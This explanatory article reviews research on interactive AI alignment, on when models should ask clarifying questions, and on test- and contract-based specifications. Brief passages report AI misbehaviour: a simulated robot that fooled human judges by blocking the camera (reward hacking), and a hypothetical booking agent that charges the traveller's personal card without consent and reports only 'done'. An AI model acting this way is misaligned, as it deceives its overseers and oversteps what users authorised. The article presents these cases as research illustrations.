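# Interactive AI Alignment: Specification, Process and Evaluation

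## What is interactive alignment, and where does the three-part division come from?

Interactive alignment is the process by which a person brings an AI system into line with their goal while using it. The idea comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design interfaces for them. Michael Terry and colleagues set it out in a paper first posted on 23 October 2023. They argue that anyone who asks an AI system for something has to settle what it should produce (specification alignment), how it should produce it (process alignment), and whether the result is what they wanted (evaluation alignment). Terry and colleagues want designers to build tools for each into the interface.

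"Alignment" is an older and broader term than "interactive alignment". In AI research, it covers all efforts to make systems pursue the ends that people actually have. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) traces the concern to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Researchers call the difficulty of conveying that purpose the specification problem. A designer cannot write down everything that matters, so the designer uses a proxy, such as a score to maximise, and a system can do very well on the proxy without doing what the designer wanted. Shen and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was trained on human approval to grab a ball. It learned to hold its hand between the ball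 and the camera, which made it look to the judges as if it had succeeded.

In most of this research, a developer specifies the system's purpose before the product ships. Terry and colleagues instead consider the user, who also has a purpose in mind when typing a request, usually states it incompletely, and can tell how it went only from the output.

### From giving commands to describing results

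The idea of interactive alignment starts from a change in how people use computers. In *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2023) divides the history of computing into three styles of use. From about 1945, people submitted whole jobs in a batch, often as a deck of punched cards, and collected the printout the next morning. One mistake in the deck could ruin the whole job. From about 1964, they gave commands one at a time and saw the result of each before giving the next, as people still do with command lines and the windows and icons of a modern desktop. With generative AI, users state the result they want and leave the steps to the machine, which Nielsen calls intent-based outcome specification.

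Nielsen's example is a science-fiction magazine cover showing a cowboy dressed as an astronaut on an airless world, with two red moons overhead. An illustrator using Photoshop in 2021 would have needed hundreds of commands to make it. Bing Image Creator returned four candidates in a few seconds, but Nielsen did not like the space suits and could only try to change them by asking again.

Someone who draws a cover by issuing hundreds of commands knows how every part of it came about, can undo the last stroke, and need not have decided on the space suits before starting. Issuing commands is tedious, but it lets the user check the work and change their mind along the way. A user who only describes the cover loses those opportunities, and Nielsen remarks that errors are harder to correct when people do not know how the machine produced them.

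People had been describing the results they wanted to databases and search engines for decades before generative AI, so the "new paradigm" after sixty years is less of a clean break than it sounds. Generative AI expanded the range of things a person can ask for in this way and hid more of the work. Nielsen's later *Intent by Discovery* describes the user as a supervisor rather than an operator, and argues that carrying out a task now takes little effort while judging the result has become the bottleneck. Nielsen also expects more detail in a request than he did in 2023. "Plan my Chicago trip" is of little use to an AI system, he writes, until it has the budget, the meetings that cannot move, and a decision on whether it may buy the tickets.

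### Norman's two gulfs

To turn this shift into a set of design problems, Terry and colleagues went back to a much older account of why machines are hard to use. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, starts from a mismatch between people's goals, which are in terms that matter to them, and a machine's physical controls and states. For example, someone filling a bath cares about the temperature and total flow of the water, but one tap controls the flow of hot water and the other the flow of cold. Making the water hotter without changing the total flow means turning both taps at once.

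Norman, a cognitive scientist, describes the mismatch as two gulfs, an image he credits to his colleagues Jim Hollan and Ed Hutchins. A person crosses the gulf of execution by working out which actions on the machine's controls will achieve their goals, and the gulf of evaluation by judging from what the machine then shows whether they succeeded. Norman divides this process into seven stages: setting a goal, forming an intention, working out a sequence of actions, carrying it out, perceiving the system's new state, interpreting it, and comparing it with the goal. Earlier versions of his theory had four stages, and he writes that he does not believe clean, separable stages exist.

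Users can build the bridge by learning and planning, and designers can build it by making controls and displays that fit what people care about. On a single-lever tap, for example, moving the lever in one direction changes the flow and moving it in the other changes the temperature.

Norman's own refrigerator shows a harder case. It had one dial marked "freezer" and another marked "fresh food", but neither worked as labeled. Norman suspected this was because the appliance had a single cooling unit and a single thermostat. The dials interacted, and the temperature took 24 hours to settle after each change. Norman thought a short description of the mechanism would have made the refrigerator usable. His remedy for a confusing machine is a good conceptual model, meaning an understanding of how the machine works that is accurate enough to predict what it will do.

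### How two gulfs become three

Terry and colleagues begin with a simpler cycle of three steps: the user provides input, the system executes, and the user assesses the output. Norman uses "execution" for what the person does to the controls, but in this cycle it means the work the machine does after the person has finished asking, which is the step that has grown.

In another of Norman's examples, a person starts with one vague intention, ends up with four, and carries out all of them. The person looks at the draft of a letter and decides to improve its appearance. That doesn't specify what to change, so they think further and decide to turn the indented paragraphs into block paragraphs. To do that, they have to replace one formatting code with another throughout the file. To see whether it worked, they have to format the file again and print it.

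Now suppose the same person gives the letter to a language model and asks only for a better-looking version. The model's output will reflect some interpretation of "better", which may or may not involve paragraphs. Terry and colleagues call the difference between that interpretation and the user's the specification gulf. The model also chooses the edits, and it may reach a result in a way no person would, which creates a process gulf between the model's way of working and a person's. Finally, the user receives a letter they did not format and must check whether it looks better and whether anything else changed. This validation gulf derives from Norman's gulf of evaluation.

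Terry and colleagues' main addition is the process gulf, which they illustrate with the diffusion models behind many image generators. These models start from an image of random noise and transform it step by step into a picture. People don't paint this way, so an illustrator who wants to move a figure to the left has no brushstroke to undo. Norman's remedy of explaining how the system works is also harder to apply here. He could imagine a two-sentence description that would have made his refrigerator easy to control, whereas researchers have needed considerable effort to explain how a one-layer neural network does modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of clock faces. Terry and colleagues answer that users seldom need that much detail, since a coarser description can still give them meaningful control, though they acknowledge that some gulfs may be impossible to bridge.

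Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues also start from Norman in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023), written a month before Terry and colleagues' paper, but reach a different conclusion. They argue that language models narrow the gulf of execution, because the user no longer has to operate anything, and may widen the gulf of evaluation, because the output is probabilistic. They place the new difficulty earlier, when a person turns a goal into an intention, a stage they think designers had always taken for granted. People face a blank box without knowing what the model can do, how to instruct it, or what to expect back. A later review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), describes this gulf of envisioning more simply as the distance between what users intend and the prompts they write. Terry and colleagues include much of the same difficulty in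 specification.

Shankar and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler*, also draw three gulfs from Norman, for people who use language models to analyse large collections of documents. Their gulfs lie between the user and the documents (comprehension), between the user and the chain of model instructions (specification), and between those instructions and the documents (generalization). The generalization gulf does not fit neatly into Terry and colleagues' division. It covers cases where the instructions capture the user's intent perfectly but the model still gets long or complicated documents wrong. Terry and colleagues would class this as a failure of performance, which they separate from specification, and the user discovers it only when checking the output. The three-part division therefore depends not only on Norman's theory but also on which parties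 a researcher includes, and Terry and colleagues include one person, one machine and one result.

### Three kinds of alignment and one TODO app

Terry and colleagues use the request "Write a TODO app" as an example. It specifies a program that keeps a to-do list but leaves nearly everything else open, including the device it should run on, its features and its appearance.

Specification alignment is agreement between user and system on what the system should produce. Terry and colleagues define it as a process. The user states the goal or the system infers it, the user confirms that the system's interpretation matches their own and has no unwanted side effects, and the two refine it until the match is good enough. If a user asks for a to-do list program, the program is the *outcome specification*, and a requirement that it run on a phone would be one of the *constraints and desiderata*, the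 further conditions on an acceptable result. The user and system also have to agree on what the system is able to produce, so a chatbot is taking part in specification alignment when it declines to write a college admissions essay but offers to proofread one.

The definition covers only how the AI interprets the request. An image generator that returns a photorealistic picture but leaves out half the requested details has a specification problem, whereas one that includes every detail in an ugly picture has understood the request and done the job badly. The user and the AI don't have to agree on the request before work starts. With a to-do app, it may be quicker to generate some code and correct it afterwards, since a bad first draft wastes little time. Terry and colleagues make an exception for actions that are expensive, unsafe or impossible to undo, for which the user should see the plan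 first.

Process alignment is agreement on how the system will produce the result, and it requires that the user can see or influence the process. It has two parts. *Means alignment* concerns whether the method is acceptable: safe, affordable, consistent with the user's values, and perhaps even compatible with their wish to feel that the work is theirs. *Control alignment* concerns whether the user can access the steps and change them. Two to-do apps can look and behave identically although one contains code that closely matches somebody else's published project. A user who objects to that is objecting to the means, not the specification. Terry and colleagues point to the coding assistant Copilot, which has a setting that blocks suggestions matching public code. Control is harder to provide. Their main example is a spreadsheet tool by Liu and colleagues that turns generated code back into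 plain-language steps for the user to edit.

Evaluation alignment, which the 2023 version calls "evaluation support", means helping the user to verify and understand what the system made. If the to-do app arrives as hundreds of lines of code, the system could add comments, summarise the code in ordinary language, draw a diagram of its structure, or run it. *Verification* means checking that the app does what the user asked, which a person who cannot program can do by watching it run, adding a task and ticking it off. Anyone who has to maintain the app next year needs *comprehension* of the code itself, and the comments and diagram are more useful for that. Terry and colleagues call comprehension a much stronger requirement, and one to aim for as systems come to match or exceed the expertise of their users. Both verification and comprehension concern the output, and Terry and colleagues keep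 them separate from interpretability research, which studies how the model arrived at that output internally.

### Describing a product with the scheme

Terry and colleagues offer the three terms as a vocabulary for analyzing existing products. One example is Midjourney, a commercial image generator that returns several pictures for each prompt the user types.

Midjourney helps users specify what they want mostly after it has generated images. A user can pick the picture nearest to what they had in mind and ask for "variations", which keep its general style and composition. The "shorten" command highlights the words that most influenced the output, so the user can see, for example, that one adjective had a large effect and another had none. Users can also upload a picture and have "describe" return four prompts that might suit it, which shows them the sort of language the system responds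 to.

Midjourney offers much less support for process alignment. A parameter called "chaos" sets how much the pictures in a batch differ from one another, but Midjourney doesn't show what a given value will do, so users learn by trial and error. Terry and colleagues found no support for means alignment, but suggest it could let a user ask for images that draw on one part of the training data, such as work by female artists. Midjourney has no special support for evaluation and perhaps needs little, because people can take in a picture at a glance. Images are harder to check against a long prompt, so Terry and colleagues imagine a display that links each object in the prompt to its place in the image, making any missing object easy to spot.

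The scheme is most useful for showing what a system lacks. It shows that Midjourney users have no control over the sources of an image, which a list of commands would not reveal. Terry and colleagues compare Midjourney with PromptPaint, a research system. PromptPaint lets users mix prompts as if on a painter's palette, which Terry and colleagues count as specification, and swap one prompt for another partway through generation, which they count as control of the process. They found nothing in PromptPaint to help with evaluation either.

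Terry and colleagues only classified Midjourney's features, working from its commands and documentation. They observed no users, so their account doesn't show whether "shorten" leads people to better prompts. Some of their classifications are also debatable. They count "variations" as specification because the user is asking for "more like this one", but the user never learns how the system interpreted "like".

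### What the proposal leaves out

Terry and colleagues focus mainly on one user working with one AI system. They acknowledge that designers and society also have a stake, and that a group working with an AI system would have to agree among themselves, but they leave these issues to others. They also warn against reading the scheme as a demand for full agreement before any work begins. An interface that asked users detailed questions about every to-do app would be worse than one that guessed.

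The larger omission is most of what alignment researchers worry about. Means alignment has room for safe methods, and the advice about irreversible actions is safety advice, but Terry and colleagues say little about systems that exploit loopholes in their instructions, as the robot with its hand in front of the camera did, or systems that deceive the people using them. This matters to the definitions because confirming that the system has understood the request works only if the system reports its understanding accurately. Terry and colleagues concede that their examples use weaker AI than safety researchers usually have in mind. They expect the lessons to carry over to far more capable systems, but in 2023 this was a hope that their examples did not test.

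### How the idea spread

The proposal shares authors and ideas with work on "bidirectional" alignment, so the two lines of work are not independent support for each other. In June 2024 Shen and colleagues published a review of more than 400 papers on alignment, using a working definition of the term from Terry and colleagues. Terry and his co-author Meredith Ringel Morris also co-wrote the review. It argues that most research treats alignment as one-way, with AI adjusting to people once and for all, and calls for a second direction in which people learn to understand, criticise and adapt to AI. When Terry and colleagues posted the second version of their own paper in September 2024, they cited the review and adopted the term "bidirectional". Shen, Knearem and colleagues, again including Terry and Morris, then presented the argument in *Position* (2025) at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning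 conferences.

Researchers outside that circle have since adopted the terms, sometimes changing their meaning. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) applies evaluation alignment to the interfaces where people judge model outputs to provide training feedback. This brings the idea back to model development, where the person checking an answer is often not the person who wanted it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) uses the three terms to name failures that tests of single responses miss, such as correct answers that users cannot verify.

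The fullest extension so far is for agents, AI systems that plan and act with tools on a user's behalf. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) keeps the three parts as a core loop and follows a traveller who wants an "affordable and convenient" flight to a conference near Washington. Specification works much as it did in 2023. The agent proposes flying from LaGuardia to the city's closest airport for under $400, and the traveller replies that JFK would be fine if it saved at least $100. Process changes once the system can spend money. In another case, the company payment account has expired, so the agent books the right flight but charges the traveller's personal card without their agreement and reports only that the booking is done. Evaluation calls for a message that compares the price and arrival time with what the traveller asked for, since "confirmed" doesn't show whether the flight lands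 before the deadline.

Long and Chilton add two further parts because people use agents repeatedly. *Adaptation* is deciding what an agent should carry forward. The $100 trade-off made sense for one trip and may be wrong for the next, but it can become a default if the traveller keeps accepting it. *Recalibration* applies to the traveller, who after several good bookings may start reading only the summary, or assume that the agent remembers a preference it never stored. *SPEAR* is a position paper and its flight examples are invented, so it offers no evidence that designing for five parts works better than designing for three. It does show a limit of the original cycle, which runs from one request to one result and leaves out what the user and agent carry into the next request.

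## When should an AI ask what the user means before it acts?

Most requests to an AI system have more than one reasonable reading. The system can pick one and act on it, or it can ask the user. Questions take up the user's time, but wrong guesses can take up much more, so the choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. Designers have had a workable rule for this since 1999, but recent measurements show that language models usually guess instead of asking.

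### Why people leave things out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi et al., 2025) calls a request underspecified when it omits an essential requirement, so that several valid but inconsistent responses remain possible. In the paper's example, a developer writes instructions for a travel-advice chatbot that cover its tone and forbid it to handle bookings, but don't mention visas. A traveller who asks for a one-week itinerary in China may then get one with no warning about entry requirements.

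People leave some requirements out deliberately because they expect the AI to fill the gaps with common sense, as a colleague would. They don't think of others because those requirements matter only occasionally. For example, a visa reminder is irrelevant to a domestic trip, and a chatbot may run for months before it suggests a dangerous activity. Developers tend to start with a short prompt and add an instruction each time something goes wrong, so they learn only about the faults they happen to see. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) also points out that some users don't yet know what they need when they start typing.

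Writing every requirement into the prompt doesn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues added more requirements to a single prompt, the models followed them less reliably, and accuracy fell by as much as 19%.

### What the gaps cost

Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and tested prompts that stated some and left out others. Accuracy on a requirement fell by 22.6% on average when the prompt did not state it. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. This was most common for formatting requirements (70.7%) and least common for requirements that apply only under certain conditions (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather.

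Even if a model guesses unstated requirements correctly, a newer version may not. When Yang and colleagues moved the same prompts to a newer version, large drops in accuracy were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. A developer who relied on the old model's guesses could lose the behavior they wanted without changing the prompt.

Supplying missing details later in the conversation doesn't fully make up for leaving them out at the start. Laban and Hayashi took complete instructions and split them into pieces. One was a school arithmetic problem about a boy making snowballs, some of which melt. In the split version, a simulated user first asked how long it would be before the boy was ready for the snowball fight, then gave the rates of making and melting in later messages. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90% with the whole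 instruction at once to 65% with the pieces. The user was always willing to supply every piece, so missing information can't explain the drop. The models assumed details early, proposed finished answers too soon, and then relied on those answers when new facts contradicted them.

Those models date from early 2025, but *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports that the gap persists. The paper also reports that the gap depends on the combination of task and model, and that a model with strong one-shot results may still do poorly in conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extends the finding to questions that require several facts, with or without a search tool. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), where simulated users also changed their minds during the conversation, accuracy fell by up to about 30% relative to its one-shot level.

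The harm from not asking is clearest with coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) built 100 test jobs from real commissions on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and gave the agents only an incomplete opening request. When GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, could not ask questions, its software passed every test on 6% of the jobs. That rose to 49% after it questioned a simulated client, and to 75% when it was given the full requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash, another inexpensive model, scored 5%, 39% and 71% under the same three conditions.

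Asking questions therefore recovered somewhat more than half of the loss caused by the missing information. The agents could have recovered more, since Li and colleagues did not limit the number of questions. When the agent stopped asking, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model.

### How rarely models ask

Li and colleagues had told their agents to ask, but models in ordinary chat seldom do. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, used a language model to label the turns in logs from two chat services. The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users clarified in 6% of theirs. In a third set of logs, people playing the assistant also clarified in only 2% of their turns, although the paper presents the difference as a threefold gap between people and models.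 Users' corrections are better evidence of a problem. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with models and 3% with human assistants, though the tasks were not quite the same.

Shaikh and colleagues built Rifts, a set of 1,740 opening messages, from these logs. Some call for a clarifying question, some for a follow-up question, and some for neither. One reads, in full, "I need to remove a heart". Models of the GPT-4o generation scored 23% on average, below the 33% expected from random choice, because they almost always answered straight away. They responded correctly to 96% of the messages that needed no question but only 2% of the others.

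*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) shortened 500 real software bug reports, leaving out important details, and found that agents, too, went ahead without asking unless their instructions told them to interact. Requiring them to ask questions raised success rates by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the score it got with the full reports.

An agent that is required to ask questions doesn't have to judge when a question is necessary, which is the harder problem. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, left that judgment to the agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to decide for itself what to ask. On software tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. The three other models in the study scored even lower on both kinds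 of task when they had to decide what to ask. The test is severe, because each task had three to five gaps and an agent had to resolve all of them to pass.

### Questions, restatements and choice panels

A question works best when it names the alternatives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that spends 30 steps building a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. The user could have answered "Fiscal or calendar?" in a second. A coding assistant can also phrase its question as a test, asking whether a certain input should give a certain result.

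Alternatively, the system can restate the request as it understands it and let the user object. In an example from Terry and colleagues, a coding assistant responds to "Write a TODO app" by describing a program in JavaScript and HTML that lets users add and delete items. A user who wanted something else finds out before the assistant writes any code. Li and colleagues' results suggest that restating the request is worthwhile even after a long exchange of questions. When the client had explained a requirement in full, the models' later answers about it were still wrong 2.8% to 6.4% of the time.

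But a correct restatement doesn't guarantee correct work. On one Upwork job, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly stated that the program should report an error for badly formed historical data, but its code converted the bad data into a valid empty list and reported nothing. Across the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, between 6% and 8% of requirements had a correct explanation but failing code. A restatement also exposes only the assumptions it mentions.

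When several details are missing, a form may be quicker than a conversation. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes a system that looks up the relevant records and writes a small interface for each request. For a flight booking, the interface shows the available flights and has controls only for the choices still open. In a survey of reviewers, these interfaces cut the average exchange from 3.4 rounds to 1.2. They also give users real options to react to, although someone whose preferred flight is missing may not realise it exists.

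Sometimes the system needs to tell the user that it can't do what they want. A blank chat box shows little about what a system can do, so many chatbots display sample requests. Terry and colleagues want the system to explain its limits when they become relevant, for instance when a user asks for code in a programming language that wasn't in the model's training data. One of the Rifts messages asks for a prediction of a football match, which a model without current information should not simply give. Terry and colleagues doubt that a very general system could describe its abilities completely, since even its developers may not know them all.

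### A rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats whether to ask as a decision under uncertainty. Its test case was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, LookOut filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

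The rule is to choose whichever option has the highest expected value. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Each option has one value if they want it and another if they don't, and its expected value is the average of the two, weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that acting is worth 1 if the user wanted it and −3 if not. Asking is worth 0.8 if they wanted the action, slightly less than 1 because they had to answer, and −0.1 if the question was a pointless interruption. Doing nothing is worth 0. Then:

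- Acting: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−3) = 4*p* − 3
- Asking: *p* × 0.8 + (1 − *p*) × (−0.1) = 0.9*p* − 0.1
- Doing nothing: 0

Asking is better than doing nothing once *p* exceeds 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and acting is better than asking once *p* exceeds 2.9/3.1, or about 0.94. The system should ask when *p* is between these values. If it couldn't ask, it should act whenever *p* exceeds 0.75, so it should be more cautious about acting when it can ask a question that is only a small burden.

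If a wrong action loses only 0.2, the value of acting becomes 1.2*p* − 0.2. Acting is then better than asking once *p* exceeds about 0.33, so the range where asking is worthwhile shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.33.

| Probability that the user wants the action | Act, if a mistake costs 3 | Act, if a mistake costs 0.2 | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.60 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0 |
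| 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0 |

An assistant that is 60% sure what the user means should ask before it emails an invitation to twenty people, but it can open a calendar window without asking because the user can close it.

The values also change with circumstances. An unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting rises. If the user is in a hurry, failing to act is worse and the threshold falls. LookOut let users set the thresholds themselves. It could also do less when it was unsure. For example, if it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the likely week and left the rest to the user.

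The rule is hard to apply to a language model because *p* is hard to estimate. LookOut dealt with one kind of action and had learned from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. A request for a to-do app can be read in many more ways. One method is to have the model answer several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of ambiguity. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that this often fails for code. Answers to underspecified tasks were 2.79 times as inconsistent on average, but on a large fraction of the tasks the model chose the same reading every time. Estimating *p* from that agreement would give a value close to 1, and under Horvitz's rule the system would then act. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested whether models could tell complete bug reports from incomplete ones. Only two of the six models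 did well, Claude Sonnet 4 at 89% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 84%.

### Before, during or after the work

Terry and colleagues say a system can present its interpretation before it acts, while it acts, or after it has finished. The last two suit work like the to-do app, where a bad first draft wastes little. For instance, a code-writing system might produce several versions and then ask which is closest to what the user meant.

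For the same reason, Terry and colleagues aim for "appropriate" alignment, meaning as much agreement as the task calls for. Copilot shows suggestions that a programmer can ignore, so a misreading does almost no harm, as in the less harmful of the two cases above. They don't say how a designer should determine what is appropriate. Horvitz's rule offers one way, because it weighs the same downsides they mention.

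An agent may take hundreds of steps on the basis of an early mistake. Li and colleagues compared agents that had to finish asking questions before coding with agents that could ask at any point. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 49% of jobs when it asked first and 26% when it could ask at any point, and GLM-5.3 Flash passed 39% and 13%. Li and colleagues suspect that agents that learn new facts halfway through a job confuse their old assumptions with the current requirements. That would fit what Laban and Hayashi saw in chat.

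However, an agent can't ask about a gap it hasn't found. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the task description, it uncovered 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because their agents could inspect the client's files before and between questions. Together, the two results suggest that an agent should explore first, then ask questions before it starts to build.

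The best time to ask also depends on what is missing. Gulati and colleagues interrupted agents at fixed points to supply a missing detail. On one set of short tasks, agents that never received a missing part of the goal succeeded on 40% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. Supplying it after a tenth of the work raised this to 78%, almost as good as supplying it at the start. Supplying it halfway through raised success to only 44%, and supplying it later made no difference. The benefit of details about inputs, such as which data source to use, fell more slowly, and these details still helped a little at the halfway point.

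Gulati and colleagues conclude that a clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Their own results for software repair contradict this, since agents that learned the goal after 90% of the work succeeded on 71% of tasks, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. Each of these comparisons used only about 20 pairings of task and model, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single number. When the models could choose whether and when to ask on a set of office tasks, they asked late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

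### Training models to ask, and users who cannot answer

Models can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters using a reward that combined the share of gaps its questions resolved with the share of its questions that were relevant. Under this reward, an agent that asks 50 questions, 8% of them relevant, and resolves four gaps out of five scores only 14.5%. Training improved the model's questions and its success rate, and the gains carried over between database and software tasks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also uses rewards to teach agents to ask better questions about software. On the benchmark in *When Interfaces Speak*, a far smaller model trained to produce choice panels and act on the answers completed 58% of tasks, up from 9% before training, compared with 47% for Claude Opus 5.

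These experiments show that a model can learn to get information out of someone who has it, but not that the trained models do better with real users, because other programs played the user. Trinh and colleagues use a language model that compares each question with a list of known gaps. It returns the stored answer if there is a match and the words "irrelevant question" if there isn't. Li and colleagues' simulated client has the complete requirements, and a second model checks its replies before the agent sees them. Even so, more than half of the 561 replies that the checker sent back had been wrong in the first draft. A real client has no checker and may be too busy to reply.

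Many users don't have an answer ready when an AI asks what they mean. Someone who asks for a to-do app may have no view on what should happen to finished items until they see a list full of them. Asking earlier forces a decision they aren't ready to make, and answering several such questions can be more work than the task itself. Horvitz's rule can account for this by assigning a value much lower than 0.8 to a question the user can't answer. If that value is only 0.1 even when the user wants the action, and the penalty for a mistake is 0.2, then asking is never the best choice, whatever the value of *p*.

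For these users, Terry and colleagues' advice to act first and correct later makes sense, provided that mistakes do little harm and are easy to fix. An early draft gives the user something to react to, but it may also mislead the model, since Laban and Hayashi found that models rely too heavily on their first attempts. One way to avoid this is to discard the draft once it has helped the user decide what they want. The system can then gather those decisions into a single complete request and start again from that.

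## Can examples, tests and structured specifications convey a goal better than prose?

A request can have two readings even when the user believes it is complete. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of asking an AI for code that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. Language models typically write the first, so a user who wanted the second gets code that runs and looks right, and may not notice the difference.

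The user could rule out the wrong reading with a longer sentence, but giving the list and the expected answer is easier. A computer can also run the program on that list and check the answer, which it can't do with a sentence. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the term *intent formalization* for turning what a user wants into statements that a machine can check. Language models can now write many of these statements, but it is harder to establish whether the statements match what the user meant.

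### From one example to a complete description

Lahiri arranges the options by how much of a program's behavior they specify. A *test* gives one input and the output it should produce. A *code contract* is a condition that the computer checks whenever the program runs. For the second reading of "remove duplicates", Lahiri writes two conditions: every number in the result must occur exactly once in the original list, and every number that occurs exactly once in the original must be in the result. Contracts can be useful even when a model writes them; model-written ones caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects.

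A *logical contract* states the conditions in a language such as Dafny, whose verifier tries to prove that the code meets them for every possible input. The most complete specifications use a *domain-specific language*, a notation for one narrow kind of program, and a compiler can produce the program from them. Researchers have used one such language to turn prose standards for 20 network formats into code that reads those formats.

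Each step covers more cases, but fewer people can read the result. Almost anyone can judge whether 1, 3, 4 is the answer they wanted, whereas judging a page of Dafny takes training. Gaps are easy to miss even in short contracts. Lahiri's two conditions accept the result 1, 1, 3, 4, because the number 1 occurs exactly once in the original list. They also accept the right numbers in any order.

### When the specification is wrong

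A specification is *sound* if it accepts correct results and *complete* if it rejects incorrect ones. Lahiri measures both with tests. A specification is sound on a set of tests if it accepts the correct output of every test. To measure completeness, Lahiri alters the correct outputs and calculates the share of these that the specification rejects.

GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

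Suppose the lists are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], so the correct result is [2, 3]. The specification accepts this result, so it is sound on this test. Given four wrong results, it rejects [2, 3, 5] because 5 is in neither list and [2, 2, 3] because 2 is repeated, but it accepts [2] and the empty list, so its completeness on these four is 50%. If the specification also requires that an element be in the result if and only if it is in both lists, it rejects all four. The completeness score depends on which wrong results the researchers try, and Lahiri wants them to resemble real mistakes by people and AI systems.

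Someone still has to supply the correct outputs, and Lahiri concedes that only the user can ultimately say what they are. Proving that code meets its specification is now much easier than getting the specification right. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together wrote annotations with which 98.2% of 110 moderately complex Dafny programs passed verification. Ordinary tests still exposed weak specifications, including some for code that had passed. For *AxDafny* (2026), researchers drafted 250 specifications of programming-contest problems with a model's help and reviewed them by hand. A language model judge flagged 14 that did not match the problem as stated.

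*SWE-Proof* (2026) separates the two difficulties most clearly. Agents fixing real software issues did no better when they first wrote a formal specification and verified their code against it. When the researchers gave them a correct specification, the share of issues they resolved rose from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the verification language. Some of that gain came from learning which functions to change, but 6.9 percentage points on average did not. The agents benefited from the information in the correct specification, whereas writing their own gave them no new information about what the user wanted. An agent that misreads "remove duplicates" can write the same mistake into its specification and then verify incorrect code against it.

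### How TiCoder finds the example worth asking about

People could avoid this problem by supplying their own examples, but they seldom supply enough. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury et al., 2022) cites research on programming by example, in which users provide sample inputs and outputs and the computer infers the program. Users in those studies struggled to think of examples that covered the range of possible inputs. The paper's tool, TiCoder, has the language model propose the examples, so the user only has to judge them.

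One of their examples is a request for a function that returns true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The person who set this task meant exactly two sequences, so `aa_bb` should return true and `aa_bb_cc` false, but the wording allows both. TiCoder handles the request in a loop:

1. It asks the model for a batch of candidate programs and a batch of candidate tests, and runs every test on every program.
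2. It scores each test by how evenly it divides the programs. If *P* programs pass and *F* fail, the score is min(*P*, *F*) / max(*P*, *F*).
3. It shows the user the test with the highest score, such as "`aa_bb_cc` should return true", and asks whether that is right.
4. If the user says yes, TiCoder deletes the programs that fail the test. If the user says no, it deletes the programs that pass.
5. It repeats this with the remaining tests, then shows the surviving programs along with the tests the user approved.

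A test that splits 100 programs evenly scores 1, a test that splits them 90 to 10 scores 0.11, and a test on which they all agree scores 0. An even split is best because TiCoder can delete half the programs whichever answer the user gives.

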